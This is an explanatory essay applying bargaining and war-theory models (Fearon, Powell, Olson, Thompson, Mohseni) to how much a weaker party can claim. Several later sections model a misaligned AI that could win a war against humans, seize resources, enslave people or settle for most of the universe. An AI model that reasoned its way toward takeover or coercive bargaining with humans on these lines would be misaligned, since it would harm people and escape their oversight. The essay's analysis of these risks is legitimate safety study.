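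This finding doesn't prove that workers and firms bargain as the principle describes. A firm that pays everyone in a job the same, without asking what each would do otherwise, would also leave wages unchanged when benefits rise. Some researchers think bargaining plays a larger part in setting pay for highly skilled workers than for others. The finding does count against a simple alternative in which firms make each worker a take-it-or-leave-it offer just good enough to beat unemployment, because higher benefits would then raise wages one for one.

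### Offers from other employers

A job offer from another employer is a more promising outside option than unemployment because it may well pay more than the worker's baseline share. But outside offers also depend on bargaining, which makes them hard to value. Talamàs imagines business graduates who tell Wall Street firms to match what Main Street pays, when Main Street pays that much only because Wall Street does. His model excludes such circular claims by giving each person the most they can justify as an ordinary bargain with some partner, without appealing to their own outside option in that bargain.

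His main example is a restaurant industry in which people work in pairs. A chef and a maître d' can make 100 together, a chef and a manager 80, a cook and a maître d' 60, and a cook and a manager 50. When delay costs little, the results are as follows:

- Chefs and maîtres d' get 50 each, because they are each other's best partners.
- A manager who works with a chef has to pay the chef 50 and keeps 30.
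- A cook who works with a manager has to leave the manager 30 and gets 20.

The cook and the manager would otherwise split their 50 equally, but because the manager could work with a chef instead, the cook gets 20 rather than 25.

This implies that small changes at the top of the market should affect pay further down, but small changes at the bottom should not affect pay at the top. Wage data could test this prediction. Suppose chefs and maîtres d' become able to make 104 together. Chefs now get 52, which leaves managers with 28, so cooks can get 22. The cooks' pay rises even though they are no more productive, because the managers' alternatives have become worse. If a cook and a manager instead become able to make 54, the cook gets all of the extra 4 and nobody else's pay changes.

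## Valuing the option of fighting a stronger party

Workers and firms can leave each other but can't simply seize what the other has. States can, and an AI system more powerful than the people who built it perhaps could too. If either side can start a war, war is an outside option for both. A party that would almost certainly lose a war can still get more from a deal than from fighting. Under alternating offers, how much it gets depends on what the winner would lose by fighting.

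### The deals that beat war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two sides go to war when both know beforehand that it is costly. They should be able to agree on something close to the war's likely result without fighting.

His model treats war as a costly lottery. Side A wins the whole pie with probability p and otherwise gets nothing, and each side pays for the fighting whatever happens. With a pie of 100, and costs of a for side A and b for side B, war is worth

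100p − a to A and 100(1 − p) − b to B.

These add up to 100 − a − b, which is less than the 100 they can divide in peace. Any split that gives A more than 100p − a but less than 100p + b is therefore better for both than fighting. These splits make up the *bargaining range*, whose width is the sum of the two costs.

In Fearon's example, two players divide $100. Either can instead start a fight that costs both of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any split in which each gets more than $30.

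The costs in the formula are relative to the value of what is at stake. A war that would do $2 billion of damage to A counts as a cost of 2 if the disputed territory is worth $100 billion, but as a cost of 50 if it is worth $4 billion.

The fact that one side expected to gain from a war isn't enough to explain it. A state that now holds 60 and values war at 85 would gain by fighting, but would gain more from a settlement that gave it 86.

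The bargaining procedure determines which of the possible deals in the range the parties reach. If Fearon's two players are equally patient and make alternating offers, they split the money evenly, because neither would give up $50 for a war worth $30. A moderate military advantage doesn't change this split. If one player's chance of winning rises from 50% to 65%, war is worth $45 to that player, still less than $50. The option to fight affects the split only when that chance exceeds 70%, because war is then worth more than $50.

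Since the two war payoffs add up to less than the pie, at most one side's option can bind when rounds are short.

### What the weaker party gets

Now suppose the dominant party would win with probability 0.9, and fighting would cost it 5 and the weaker party 6. War is worth 90 − 5 = 85 to the dominant party and 10 − 6 = 4 to the weaker one. The weaker party therefore gets between 4 and 15 in the bargaining range.

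Under alternating offers and equal patience, the baseline split is 50–50. The dominant party would get 85 by fighting, so it won't accept 50 and its outside option binds. It therefore gets 85 in the bargain, and the weaker party gets 15. The weaker party can't credibly threaten to fight, since fighting would leave it with only 4. The dominant party can't get more than 85, because under these rules a party whose option binds gets exactly what that option is worth.

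These figures are for short rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weaker party gets 15 if it makes the first offer and 13.5 if the dominant party does.

Split-the-difference gives the weaker party its 4 plus half of the remaining 11, or 9.5. If the dominant party makes every offer and can refuse to discuss changes, the weaker party gets only 4. The next table shows how a change in the war affects these three figures.

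| Change | Alternating offers | Split-the-difference | Dominant party makes every offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 9.5 | 4 |
| War costs the weaker party 2 instead of 6 | 15 | 11.5 | 8 |
| War costs the dominant party 9 instead of 5 | 19 | 11.5 | 4 |
| The dominant party's chance of winning is 0.86 instead of 0.9 | 19 | 13.5 | 8 |

Under alternating offers, the weaker party can claim as much as the dominant party would expect to lose by trying to conquer it. That is the 5 the dominant party would spend on fighting, plus the 10 it would lose on average because it might be defeated. The weaker party's own losses don't affect the terms, so a small country would gain nothing in bargaining by finding a way to shelter its people from an invasion. If it made the invasion more expensive for the dominant party, it would gain the full increase. When the dominant party makes every offer, only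 the weaker party's own prospects in a war matter.

When both sides can fight, the weaker party gets its baseline share if that share is between 4 and 15, and otherwise gets the nearer end of that range. With a baseline of 50, it gets 15. A party that is nine times as impatient as its opponent has a baseline of 10, which is within the range, so it gets 10 and neither side can credibly threaten war. A party that never gets to make an offer has a baseline of zero, so it gets 4.

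The calculation also assumes that the weaker party would resist an attack, so its own losses matter if they are large enough to make surrender the better choice. Here it would resist, because resisting is worth 4 and surrendering is worth nothing. If its losses from war were 12 instead of 6, resisting would be worth −2 and it would do better to surrender. A dominant party that expected this could take everything without fighting, and the weaker party could no longer claim 15.

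The ability to hurt an enemy is also different from the enemy's inability to bear pain. *The Power to Hurt* (2003), by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, points out that a side must bear costs of its own to impose costs on its enemy. During the Vietnam War, the American government ruled out bombing irrigation works, although this could have hurt North Vietnam badly, because President Johnson feared it would bring China into the war.

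### What the claim of 15 assumes

The most important assumption is that delay hurts both sides. The weaker party's baseline is 50 only because the dominant party also wants to settle soon, perhaps because it has to keep an army in the field or is losing trade. If the dominant party instead already controls everything in dispute and can keep using it during the talks, it has no reason to hurry, like the company whose mill kept running. The weaker party's baseline is then zero, and its claim falls to 4.

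The timing of an attack also affects how much the weaker party can get. A real army may be able to attack as soon as the other side rejects an ultimatum, just as a telephone trader can hang up after a refusal. If rounds are short, the weaker party could then get anything from 4 to 15.

To reach a deal, both sides also need similar views of how a war would go. In the example, the bargaining range is 11 wide, so it disappears if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 111%. If the weaker party thinks it has a 30% chance of winning, it values war at 24 and will refuse an offer of 15. In an extreme version of Fearon's example, both players are certain they would win, so each values a fight at $80 and they can't agree on how to divide $100.

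Fearon argues that fully rational leaders would disagree like this only if each knew something the other didn't, such as the quality of their own army or their plan of attack. Talking may not settle the disagreement, because each leader has a reason to exaggerate their side's strength.

The model assumes that neither side enjoys gambling, which Fearon thinks is true of most leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. If the parties dislike risk, the bargaining range is wider. Suppose the dominant party values a share of the pie by its square root, so that a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. If war still costs it 5% of the value of a complete victory, it will accept about 72% of the pie to avoid fighting, so the weaker party can claim almost 28%.

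Another assumption is that the parties can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they usually could. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. In principle, two princes could even hold a throne in alternate years, though apparently nobody suggested this before the Franco-Prussian War. Powell (2006) finds that the bargaining range exists even when the stakes are indivisible. In the example above, a lottery giving the dominant party a 0.87 probability of winning everything would be better for both sides than war. Sicilian Mafia bosses have apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery.

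Finally, the 15 is safe only if the dominant party will keep the deal after it grows stronger, and if war starts only by choice. The risk of an accidental war would change the baseline.

### When each side keeps what it has during the talks

In Powell's model, each side already holds something, such as territory, and keeps benefiting from it while they take turns making offers. Using force gives one side everything but does some damage to both.

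Powell calls a side dissatisfied if it would rather fight than take what it could get by bargaining without force. If the present division leaves nothing unclaimed, such bargaining would change nothing, because any gain for one side would be a loss for the other, which could refuse forever. So a side is dissatisfied only if it prefers war to what it already has, and only a dissatisfied side can credibly threaten to fight. When both sides know how much harm war would do to each of them, the satisfied side offers just enough to prevent it.

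Present holdings are an inside option, and here they replace the baseline split. In the table, war is still worth 85 to the dominant party and 4 to the weaker one.

| Weaker party holds now | Dominant party holds now | Who can credibly threaten war | Weaker party ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | The dominant party | 15 |
| 10 | 90 | Neither | 10 |
| 2 | 98 | The weaker party | 4 |

In the last row, a party with a one-in-ten chance of winning can credibly threaten war because it has so little to lose. In the middle row, the weaker party can't use the cost of conquest to ask for 15, because that cost only protects what the party already has, up to 15.

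An agreement may also create something new, such as trade. Suppose the weaker party holds 2, the dominant party holds 88, and a settlement would add another 10. If they are equally patient, they split the 10 evenly and end up with 7 and 93, a division neither would fight over.

In the model, the risk of war depends on how far the present division is from what force would bring (Powell 1996, a related article in *World Politics*). If they are close, neither side could gain enough by fighting to outweigh its losses. Some scholars of international relations instead think that peace is safest when the two sides are equally strong, and others think it is safest when one side is much stronger. Statistical studies have supported both of these views, and some have found no relationship between the balance of strength and war.

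When they are far apart, hidden information can lead to war. Suppose the weaker party holds 40 and doesn't know whether war would cost the dominant party 5 or 15. Offering 85 avoids war in either case and leaves the weaker party with 15. Offering 75 leaves it with 25 if the cost is 15, but leads to a war worth 4 to it if the cost is 5. The lower offer is better on average if the chance of the higher cost is above about 52%. A weaker party that makes the lower offer for this reason will sometimes cause a war that offering 85 would have avoided.

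As Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) point out, the parties in Powell's model never reach a peaceful deal through a series of offers and counter-offers. A dissatisfied side that receives too small an offer goes straight to war, because a counter-offer would show that it didn't prefer fighting, and the other side would then offer it less. Real governments do haggle, so the model probably leaves out something important about crises.

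### A dominant AI

Suppose the dominant party is an AI system, or several acting together, whose goals conflict with humans' goals. It would win a war with probability 0.99, and fighting would cost it 0.5. War is then worth 98.5 to the AI, so the humans' claim falls to 1.5. They can't get more by threatening to fight, because even a war that cost them nothing would be worth only 1 to them. If the AI's chance of winning were 0.999 and its cost 0.05, the humans' claim would be 0.15.

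Even the 1.5 depends on the weaker party's willingness to resist. If they could surrender and survive with nothing, they might not fight a damaging war for a 1% chance of winning, and the AI could take everything with little loss to itself. If surrender meant death, they would have nothing to lose by resisting, so the AI would have to expect a fight.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), applies the bargaining model to AIs with roughly human-level power. These AIs could carry out cyberattacks or drone attacks but would face hard choices about whether to fight. In this version of the model, war destroys a fixed fraction of the resources, whoever wins. If it destroys 20%, a side with an even chance of winning values war at 40% of the original total.

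Under that assumption, even a side that is almost sure to lose can claim a substantial share. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning but a war would destroy a fifth of everything, war is worth 79.2 out of 100 to it. Humans could then claim 20.8 under alternating offers, provided delay also hurt the AI.

But that assumption becomes less plausible as the AI becomes more powerful. Goldstein says the model doesn't apply to humans who step on ant-hills, because the costs of conflict shrink as the difference in power becomes extreme. Both parts of the weaker side's claim then approach zero, since the stronger side is almost certain to win and would give up almost nothing to do so.

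How much we can learn about AI from the bargaining model therefore depends heavily on how easily an AI could win. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that classic analyses of AI risk rely on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI's decision about whether to try is much more complicated.

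A different danger with an AI only moderately stronger than humans is that the two sides might disagree about who would win. Goldstein gives many reasons to expect this, including that there has never been such a war, that AI capabilities are hard to measure, and that weapons that kill people may not harm machines. Some humans may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put their own chance of victory at 100%. In the example with a claim of 1.5, suppose a war would cost humans 6. Their real chance of winning is 1%, but they would reject 1.5 and fight if they thought it was above 7.5%.

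The two sides might also find it harder to limit a war once it started. Human enemies often stop at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, which leaves fewer boundaries that both sides would recognise. In one of Goldstein's examples, a limited war is worth 40 out of 100 to each side and a total war only 10. If both sides expect total war, they have more reason to settle and a wider range of possible deals, but they lose far more if the talks fail.

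### Would an AI settle, and on what terms?

A *misaligned* AI is one whose goals differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. The paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* argues that such an AI would try to disempower humanity, because doing so would help it achieve a wide range of goals. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI, disagreed in a 2024 online discussion of the paper. He thinks a misaligned AI would more likely compromise.

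Barnett argues that different goals don't by themselves lead to war. Economists often model people, firms and countries as caring nothing for each other, yet these models don't usually predict war, because fighting wastes resources that the two sides could share. The models don't require the two sides to be equally strong. Barnett accepts that humans might be irrational about their chances against an AI, but notes that humans are irrational about each other too and are still mostly at peace. He still puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5% if AI transforms the economy this century.

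One reply is that even if all of this is true, the deal might leave humans with too little to live on. An AI would never give humans more resources than it would lose by getting rid of them, and that amount doesn't depend on what they need to live on. Housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take roughly 4% of the world's land, and farming currently uses about a third of the world's land. If the AI would lose the equivalent of 1.5% of the Earth's resources by exterminating humans, the best deal they could get would not support most of the people now alive, though both sides might still prefer it to war.

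Barnett answers that a very small share of a much larger future economy could still leave humans well off. But people need food and land now, and an AI that wants to expand may care most about the resources it can use early, since these determine how fast it grows.

The disagreement depends partly on the total resources at stake. Suppose an AI expects eventually to control resources worth a million Earths. A one-in-100,000 chance of defeat would then mean an expected loss of ten Earths. The AI would do better to leave humans this one, as long as that didn't slow its expansion much. If the chance of defeat were one in a billion, avoiding it would be worth only a thousandth of an Earth, and humans could claim little more than the resources the AI would use up or lose in fighting them. So Barnett's case is strongest for an AI that expects to control vast resources and has a small but real chance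 of losing.

*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partially misaligned AIs, describes an AI that could almost certainly take over but would rather not risk it. The AI asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe and leaves humans the rest. *Agenda* recommends being able to make such a deal, because getting 0.1% is far better for humans than a fight they would almost certainly lose. It also says that if this is a fair deal, "we've already failed catastrophically at alignment".

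How much the AI already has also matters. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues, in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, that treating AIs as property would push those with a reason to seize power to do so instead of negotiating. In Powell's terms, an AI that owns nothing is dissatisfied whenever it expects to gain anything from a takeover attempt. Suppose an AI weaker than humans has a 10% chance of taking over and would lose 6 by trying. Humans could remove its reason to try by giving it a little more than 4. If better security cut its chance to 5%, even an AI with nothing would have no reason to try.

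Powerful people today mostly trade with the powerless instead of destroying them, and the economist Garett Jones has taken this as evidence that a superintelligent AI would treat humans the same way. *AGI and war* replies that humans are currently the most valuable part of any economy, so a conqueror who killed them would destroy most of what was worth taking. An AI that could do their work itself would lose much less by killing them.

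## Valuing the option of leaving or withholding work

People who would lose a fight may still be able to leave, or to stay and stop working. Leaving is an outside option, so it helps only those whose deal would otherwise be worse than life elsewhere. Withholding work can help people with nowhere to go, because the stronger party loses output for as long as agreement is delayed. Both are worth little if the stronger party doesn't need what the weaker party produces.

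### What leaving requires

People benefit from the option of leaving only if they have somewhere to go, can get there, and would live better there than under the deal on offer. Suppose life under another ruler would be worth 50 to a family, but the journey costs 10 and border guards stop one family in five, which then ends up with nothing. Leaving is worth 0.8 × 50 − 10 = 30.

If a family could get 50 by bargaining, the option to leave for 30 gains it nothing. But a ruler who announces a tax makes every offer, so the family would get nothing without that option, and with it the ruler has to let the family keep 30. Most people living under a dominant AI would probably be in the same position as the taxed family, so even a poor exit option could matter to them.

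Economists have studied exit mostly in local government. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that moving between towns can work like a market, because families reveal what they want by where they live. Those who want good schools, for example, choose towns that pay for them. His model assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job. He recognised that moving has a cost, which means that a town can overcharge its residents a little before they leave.

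People who cannot leave may benefit too. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of over 500 households, argues that a minority of well-informed movers can put enough pressure on towns to benefit everyone.

Suppose a ruler has 100 subjects who each produce 100, and has to offer them all the same terms. Forty of them could leave for a life worth 30. If the ruler lets everyone keep 30, it collects 7,000. If it takes everything, the 40 leave and it collects 6,000 from the rest. It therefore lets everyone keep 30, including the 60 who cannot leave. If only 20 could leave, the ruler would take everything and lose them, because it would still collect 8,000. In this example, those who can leave protect the others only if they make up more than 30% of the population.

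People who can leave protect nobody else if the ruler can offer different terms to different people. The ruler would then pay 30 to those who could leave and nothing to the others. An AI that knew a lot about each person might find this easy.

### What the leavers take with them

The ruler in that example loses everything a leaver would have produced. A ruler would often keep part of that output, because people leave land and buildings behind.

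*Standing Tiebout on His Head* (Caplan 2001) shows that a town can overcharge landowners even if moving is free. Owners who want to escape a high local tax have to sell, and buyers pay less for a house that comes with the tax, so the owners lose the money whether they stay or go. *Competition and Monopoly Power in Local Government* (Benjamin Powell 2004) extends the argument from property taxes to most taxes on people who own property. On his blog, Bet On It, Caplan traces the problem to an unstated assumption in Tiebout's model that unhappy residents can take their real estate with them.

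Suppose each of the 40 people who could leave would leave behind land that still earns the ruler 60. Taking everything would then bring in 6,000 from those who stay and 2,400 from the empty land. The total of 8,400 is more than the 7,000 from treating everyone well, so the ruler takes everything. The ruler would treat everyone well only if more than three-quarters of the population could leave.

If people can bargain as a group, their share also depends on what the ruler could earn from what they leave behind. Suppose the two sides are equally patient and make 100 together, and leaving is worth 30 to the people. If the ruler would have nothing without them, they get 50. If the ruler could earn 60 from what they left behind, it won't accept less than that outside option, so they get 40. If it could earn 80, no deal would suit both sides, and the people would leave. An AI ruler that mainly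 wanted a region's land and energy might prefer that the people leave.

### Humans who can punish an AI or move to a rival

Thompson (2026) asks in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* when a very powerful AI would refrain from taking everything people have. The AI gives no weight to human welfare. It aims to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc, and humans own the zinc. Thompson starts with humans who can punish the AI and then weakens their position in stages.

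In the first game, the AI can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, humans can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity. They will do this only if they would lose less than by putting up with the theft. If they would lose 30 from the theft and 20 from punishing the AI, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 40 from punishing it, the AI steals.

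In the next game, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas. Each period, it can take everything or only part. If it ever takes everything, people permanently move some of their zinc production to a rival's area.

Let S be the AI's gain from taking everything now, T its gain from taking a part each period, and s its gain in each later period after a full theft. Let δ be its discount factor. Taking a part forever is worth T/(1 − δ) to the AI. Taking everything now is worth S + δs/(1 − δ), because the smaller income begins one period later. The AI holds back if

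T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI gets now by taking everything. The left-hand side is the fall from S to s in what it can take, discounted by one period.

Suppose restraint gives the AI T = 40 every period, while full theft gives it S = 100 now and s = 10 in each later period. The AI holds back if its discount factor δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. For example, restraint is worth 400 and full theft 190 when δ is 0.9, but restraint is worth only 80 and full theft 110 when δ is 0.5.

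| Change to the example | Lowest discount factor at which the AI holds back |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| The AI takes 60 each period instead of 40 | 0.44 |
| The AI takes 20 each period instead of 40 | 0.89 |
| It can still take 30 each period after a full theft | 0.86 |
| It can still take 40 or more each period after a full theft | It never holds back |

Gentler treatment requires a more patient AI. So does exit that leaves resources behind, because it raises s.

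A period in this game is how long full theft can continue before output falls. If the AI's discount factor is 0.95 a year, it holds back in the original example only if people would react within about eight years. People who would take a generation to move their industry elsewhere couldn't rely on the threat.

The rival also has to take less than the local AI would. Thompson suggests the rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. If the AIs collude, people have no exit, and patience makes collusion easier. Suppose two AIs each rule half of humanity and agree to take 80% of what people produce, so each gets 40 a period. If one took slightly less, it could attract everyone and earn almost 80 for one period, but competition would then cut its income to 10. By the same formula, an AI keeps to the agreement if its discount factor is at least 0.57. An AI patient enough to refrain from full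 theft in the original example would therefore be patient enough to collude.

### Humans trapped under one AI

Even if people have no rival to move to, the AI may still hold back from taking everything, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce much afterwards. The condition for restraint is the same as before, but s is now low because people produce less.

The idea comes from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). In the 1920s, the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily, yet most of them seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, but one who stays and keeps other thieves out gets more by taking a regular share, and he gains from protecting his subjects. Olson compares him to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water.

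This kind of ruler still takes as much as he can. Suppose people would produce 100 if they paid no tax, and 1 less for each percentage point of tax. At a 50% tax, they produce 50. The ruler takes 25, the most he can get, and they keep 25. Without him they would have 100, assuming they could keep order themselves. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, and treats this as a version of the same case. The argument rules out only the destruction of people's ability to produce, so people could have very bad lives in an outcome that counts as "avoiding catastrophe".

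Restraint also requires the ruler to expect to stay in power. Olson points out that an autocrat who expects to rule only briefly gains by confiscating property. Thompson thinks a superintelligent AI would be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can make backups of itself. But it could lose control of people to a rival or a newer system. If the AI's discount factor is 0.95 and it has a 30% chance of losing control each period, it acts as if the factor were 0.665, which is just too low for restraint in the example.

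Real rulers don't always maximise their income. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) makes this objection to Olson's assumption that they do, citing Stalin and Mao. An AI that cared only about paperclips would fit the assumption better than they did, though nobody knows whether a real AI would be so single-minded.

### An AI with one chance to take

In Thompson's last game, the AI can take from people only once, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. So it has no future income from them to protect. People can still decide how much to produce before the AI arrives.

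Suppose stealing a large stock of zinc is worth 100 to the AI, buying zinc is worth 40, and using its time elsewhere is worth 20. If people produce only enough to live on, stealing that is worth 10. The game then goes as follows:

1. If people build up a large stock, the AI steals it, because 100 is more than 40 or 20. So they produce only for subsistence.
2. The AI won't steal the little they have, because its time is worth more elsewhere.
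3. It can offer to pay now for zinc that people will produce later. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 36 to the AI, more than the 20 it could get elsewhere, so it pays.
4. People then produce the zinc and hand it over. If they didn't, the AI would take what little they had.

If the AI's discount factor is below 20/40, or 0.5, it leaves people alone and they stay at subsistence.

Thompson takes this game from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Armed caravans of usually about 70 or 80 people travelled inland to collect goods for export. They controlled the supply of guns and could easily rob most villages. A boycott wouldn't have stopped them, because the villagers couldn't move away and the caravans could always come back.

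The villagers instead left rubber, ivory and beeswax uncollected until a trader had paid for them. One trader wrote that anyone doing business there "sees himself forced to give credits". The villagers usually received things they would soon use up, such as tobacco, alcohol and cloth, so a caravan couldn't pay for goods and later take its payment back. Credit also gave traders a reason to protect indebted villagers from other caravans. By the end of the century, Angola alone was exporting goods worth almost $4 million a year from the remote interior.

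Credit worked much less well for wealth that already existed. Villagers could leave rubber in the forest, but they couldn't hide themselves or their livestock. When one chief failed to repay a trader, the trader took ten men and ten goats. Travellers rarely mentioned credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade.

Villages with a lot to steal therefore also demanded tribute before they would trade. If trading on credit is worth 36 to a caravan and robbing the village is worth 25, the caravan will pay up to 11 for permission to trade. Impatient caravans still robbed villages, but the tribute from other caravans helped cover the losses.

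The same limit applies to an AI. People can refuse to refine zinc, but they can't withhold sunlight, or land that the AI is strong enough to seize.

### What carries over to bargaining

Thompson's models are repeated and one-shot games of theft in which the amounts the AI takes or pays are fixed in advance rather than negotiated through alternating offers. The condition for restraint therefore shows whether the AI would prefer a given arrangement to full theft, but not which arrangement the two sides would reach.

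We can, however, read full theft as the AI's outside option. Spread evenly over all periods, it is worth (1 − δ)S + δs, which in the example is 19 a period at a discount factor of 0.9 and 55 at 0.5. For the AI to show restraint, it must get at least this much. Suppose people who produce 100 a period could bargain with the AI by alternating offers, and neither side received anything until they agreed. If the two were equally patient, the baseline would be 50 each. The patient AI's threat to take everything would not be credible, since 19 is less than 50. The impatient AI's outside option of 55 would bind, leaving people with 45.

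Exit carries over as a minimum for the humans, who get what leaving is worth if the AI sets the terms.

Withholding work has the same effect as a strike. If people stopped working for an AI that had been taking 70 out of 100, and could live on 10 a period in the meantime, bargaining between equally patient sides would give them 55. They would get 45 if the AI could earn 20 a period elsewhere. Unlike an ordinary strike, stopping work also leaves less for the AI to steal, so it weakens the AI's threat to steal everything.

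But hungry people are impatient. If they had nothing to live on and were nine times as impatient as the AI, their baseline would be only 10. They would do better to keep working for 30, so the AI could ignore their threat to stop. Stored food could therefore matter as much to them as a strike fund does to a union.

Even a successful boycott may not lead to a good price. Leeson expects that a caravan with no competitors would have paid villagers only slightly more than they could get by producing for subsistence. Where villagers had regular contact with the coast, one traveller complained that they asked for more than he could afford.

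### When the AI can do the work itself

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, humans can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But the games about leaving and withholding work assume that the AI wants what humans produce and can't easily replace them. If it could run the zinc mines with robots after seizing them, s would be high. In the original example, once the robots could produce 40 a period for it, the AI would seize the mines however patient it was. Olson similarly argues that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves because captives produced too little beyond their own food to be worth guarding.

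Thompson's reply is based on comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might leave mining to them, because its computing power would be worth more in other uses, such as interstellar engineering. This is a good reason to expect some trade, but it doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned.

Suppose the computing needed to do a miner's work costs the AI 64 a year, so it would pay a miner up to 64. If that cost halves every year, the most it would pay after three years is 8. A miner who needs 10 a year to survive can't accept that, even though the AI would still gain by hiring people at 8.

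Economic models of advanced AI show similar pressure on wages. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing that could replace human work. It adds that physical tasks could stay with humans for a long time if automating them takes enough computing. In a simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI only as capable as an average person cuts specialists' wages from 4.15 to 2.90 without reducing employment. People can keep their jobs alongside more capable AI if their pay still covers their outside option. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls even people's advantage in dealing with the unforeseen "strictly provisional".

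*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to relying on human work. In the paper's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans gives them resources only because it produces less without them. If it could produce 70% as much alone, it would give them at most 30% of all resources. Greater overall ability doesn't change this limit, because it raises what the AI can produce with and without people in the same proportion.

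Whether 30% is enough depends on what people need. Suppose they need 20% to be as well off as they were before AI. A deal can give them this if the AI can produce 70% as much alone as with people, but not if it can produce 85%, because it would then give up at most 15%. If people could also destroy 10% of its output in a conflict, the limit would rise to 25%, and a deal could again meet their needs. Mohseni expects both sources of leverage to shrink as AI becomes more capable.

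Competition between AIs for human help can raise people's share, but only up to the same limit, while competition between people lowers that share. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have without a deal. Mohseni finds that this happens no matter how much the AI needs what they supply.

Cheap automation also raises the opportunity cost of meeting human needs, because the land and energy that support people could run more AI. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks comparative advantage could keep most people in well-paid jobs, makes an exception for this case. If energy can be turned into computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable.

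An AI might have no interest in human output. Thompson considers an indifferent AI that harms people only as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could offer it something in return for causing less harm, but only if they make or control something it wants. Worse harm would give them more reason to look for such a thing, but wouldn't guarantee that they have one.

Such an AI might leave people alone. Mohseni agrees that people would then keep what they had before, but only if the AI could get what it wanted without taking their resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more optimistic about survival. It argues that fully developed superintelligent AIs would have no use for humans, and so no motive to exploit them as people exploit farm animals. Keeping humanity alive would require very little of such AIs, so a slight concern for human welfare might be enough.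 Without that concern, even a very small burden could be a reason to let people die out.

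## Making a weak claim larger and making it last

Under alternating offers with short rounds, a weaker party's share is the middle one of three numbers:

- its floor, which is what it would get by leaving or fighting
- its baseline share
- its ceiling, which is what remains of the pie if the stronger party gets exactly the value of its own outside option

Raising one of the other two numbers does nothing unless that number moves into the middle.

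Suppose a worker's baseline share is 10 and the firm has no good alternative. She gains nothing by raising her outside option from 2 to 9, but gains 7 by raising it from 10 to 17. If she starts at 2, the first 8 units of improvement don't increase her share, so the effort probably isn't worth starting unless she can get well past 10.

In the earlier war example, the ceiling was 15. If the dominant party's losses from fighting rise from 5 to 10, the ceiling rises to 20 and the weaker party's share rises with it. Raising the weaker party's own war payoff from 4 to 9 changes neither.

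| Weaker party's position | Its share | Gain from raising the floor by 5 | Gain from raising the baseline by 5 | Gain from raising the ceiling by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor 2, baseline 10, ceiling 40 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Floor 15, baseline 10, ceiling 40 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor 4, baseline 50, ceiling 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Humans facing an AI that could get 98.5 by fighting are in the third position if they can make counter-offers and delay hurts the AI. They can get at most 1.5, and each percentage point they take off the AI's chance of winning raises that maximum by 1.

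### Patience, income and the last word

The baseline depends on how much each side loses by waiting. With discount rates of 9% a year for the worker and 1% for the firm, she gets 10. There are three ways to raise this to about 18:

- She halves her own rate to 4.5%, perhaps by saving enough to live on.
- She doubles the firm's rate to 2%, by making delay more expensive for it.
- She finds an income of 0.81 a year that lasts as long as the talks do. At her discount rate, this is worth 9 in total.

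Income during delay is especially useful to an impatient party. Each unit of the income's total value adds 0.9 to this worker's share, compared with 0.5 if she were as patient as the firm.

Savings and income also work without a threat, as long as the firm knows about them. Making delay expensive for the firm usually means doing something costly, such as striking, and the firm will question whether she would do it. None of the three methods can raise her share above the ceiling. If the firm could get 85 elsewhere, she would get 15 instead of 18.

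Winning the right to make offers can matter more than any of these, since a party that can only accept or refuse has a baseline of zero. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) tested the effect of this right on AI agents. A seller could spend 8 to adapt a product for a buyer, raising its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. In theory, a seller won't do this without a contract if the buyer makes the only offer, because the buyer has no reason to repay the 8. When the seller made the only offer, every seller adapted the product and asked for 21 or 22, and every buyer accepted.

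But when the buyer also had the right to buy an adapted product for 15, no seller adapted the product. Adapting would have earned a seller 7, while the ordinary product sold for 9 or 10. The last word is worth much less if the other side already holds an option at a fixed price. It is also hard to obtain, because a dominant party has no reason to give it up unless a law or a third party forces it to.

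### Paying for a better alternative

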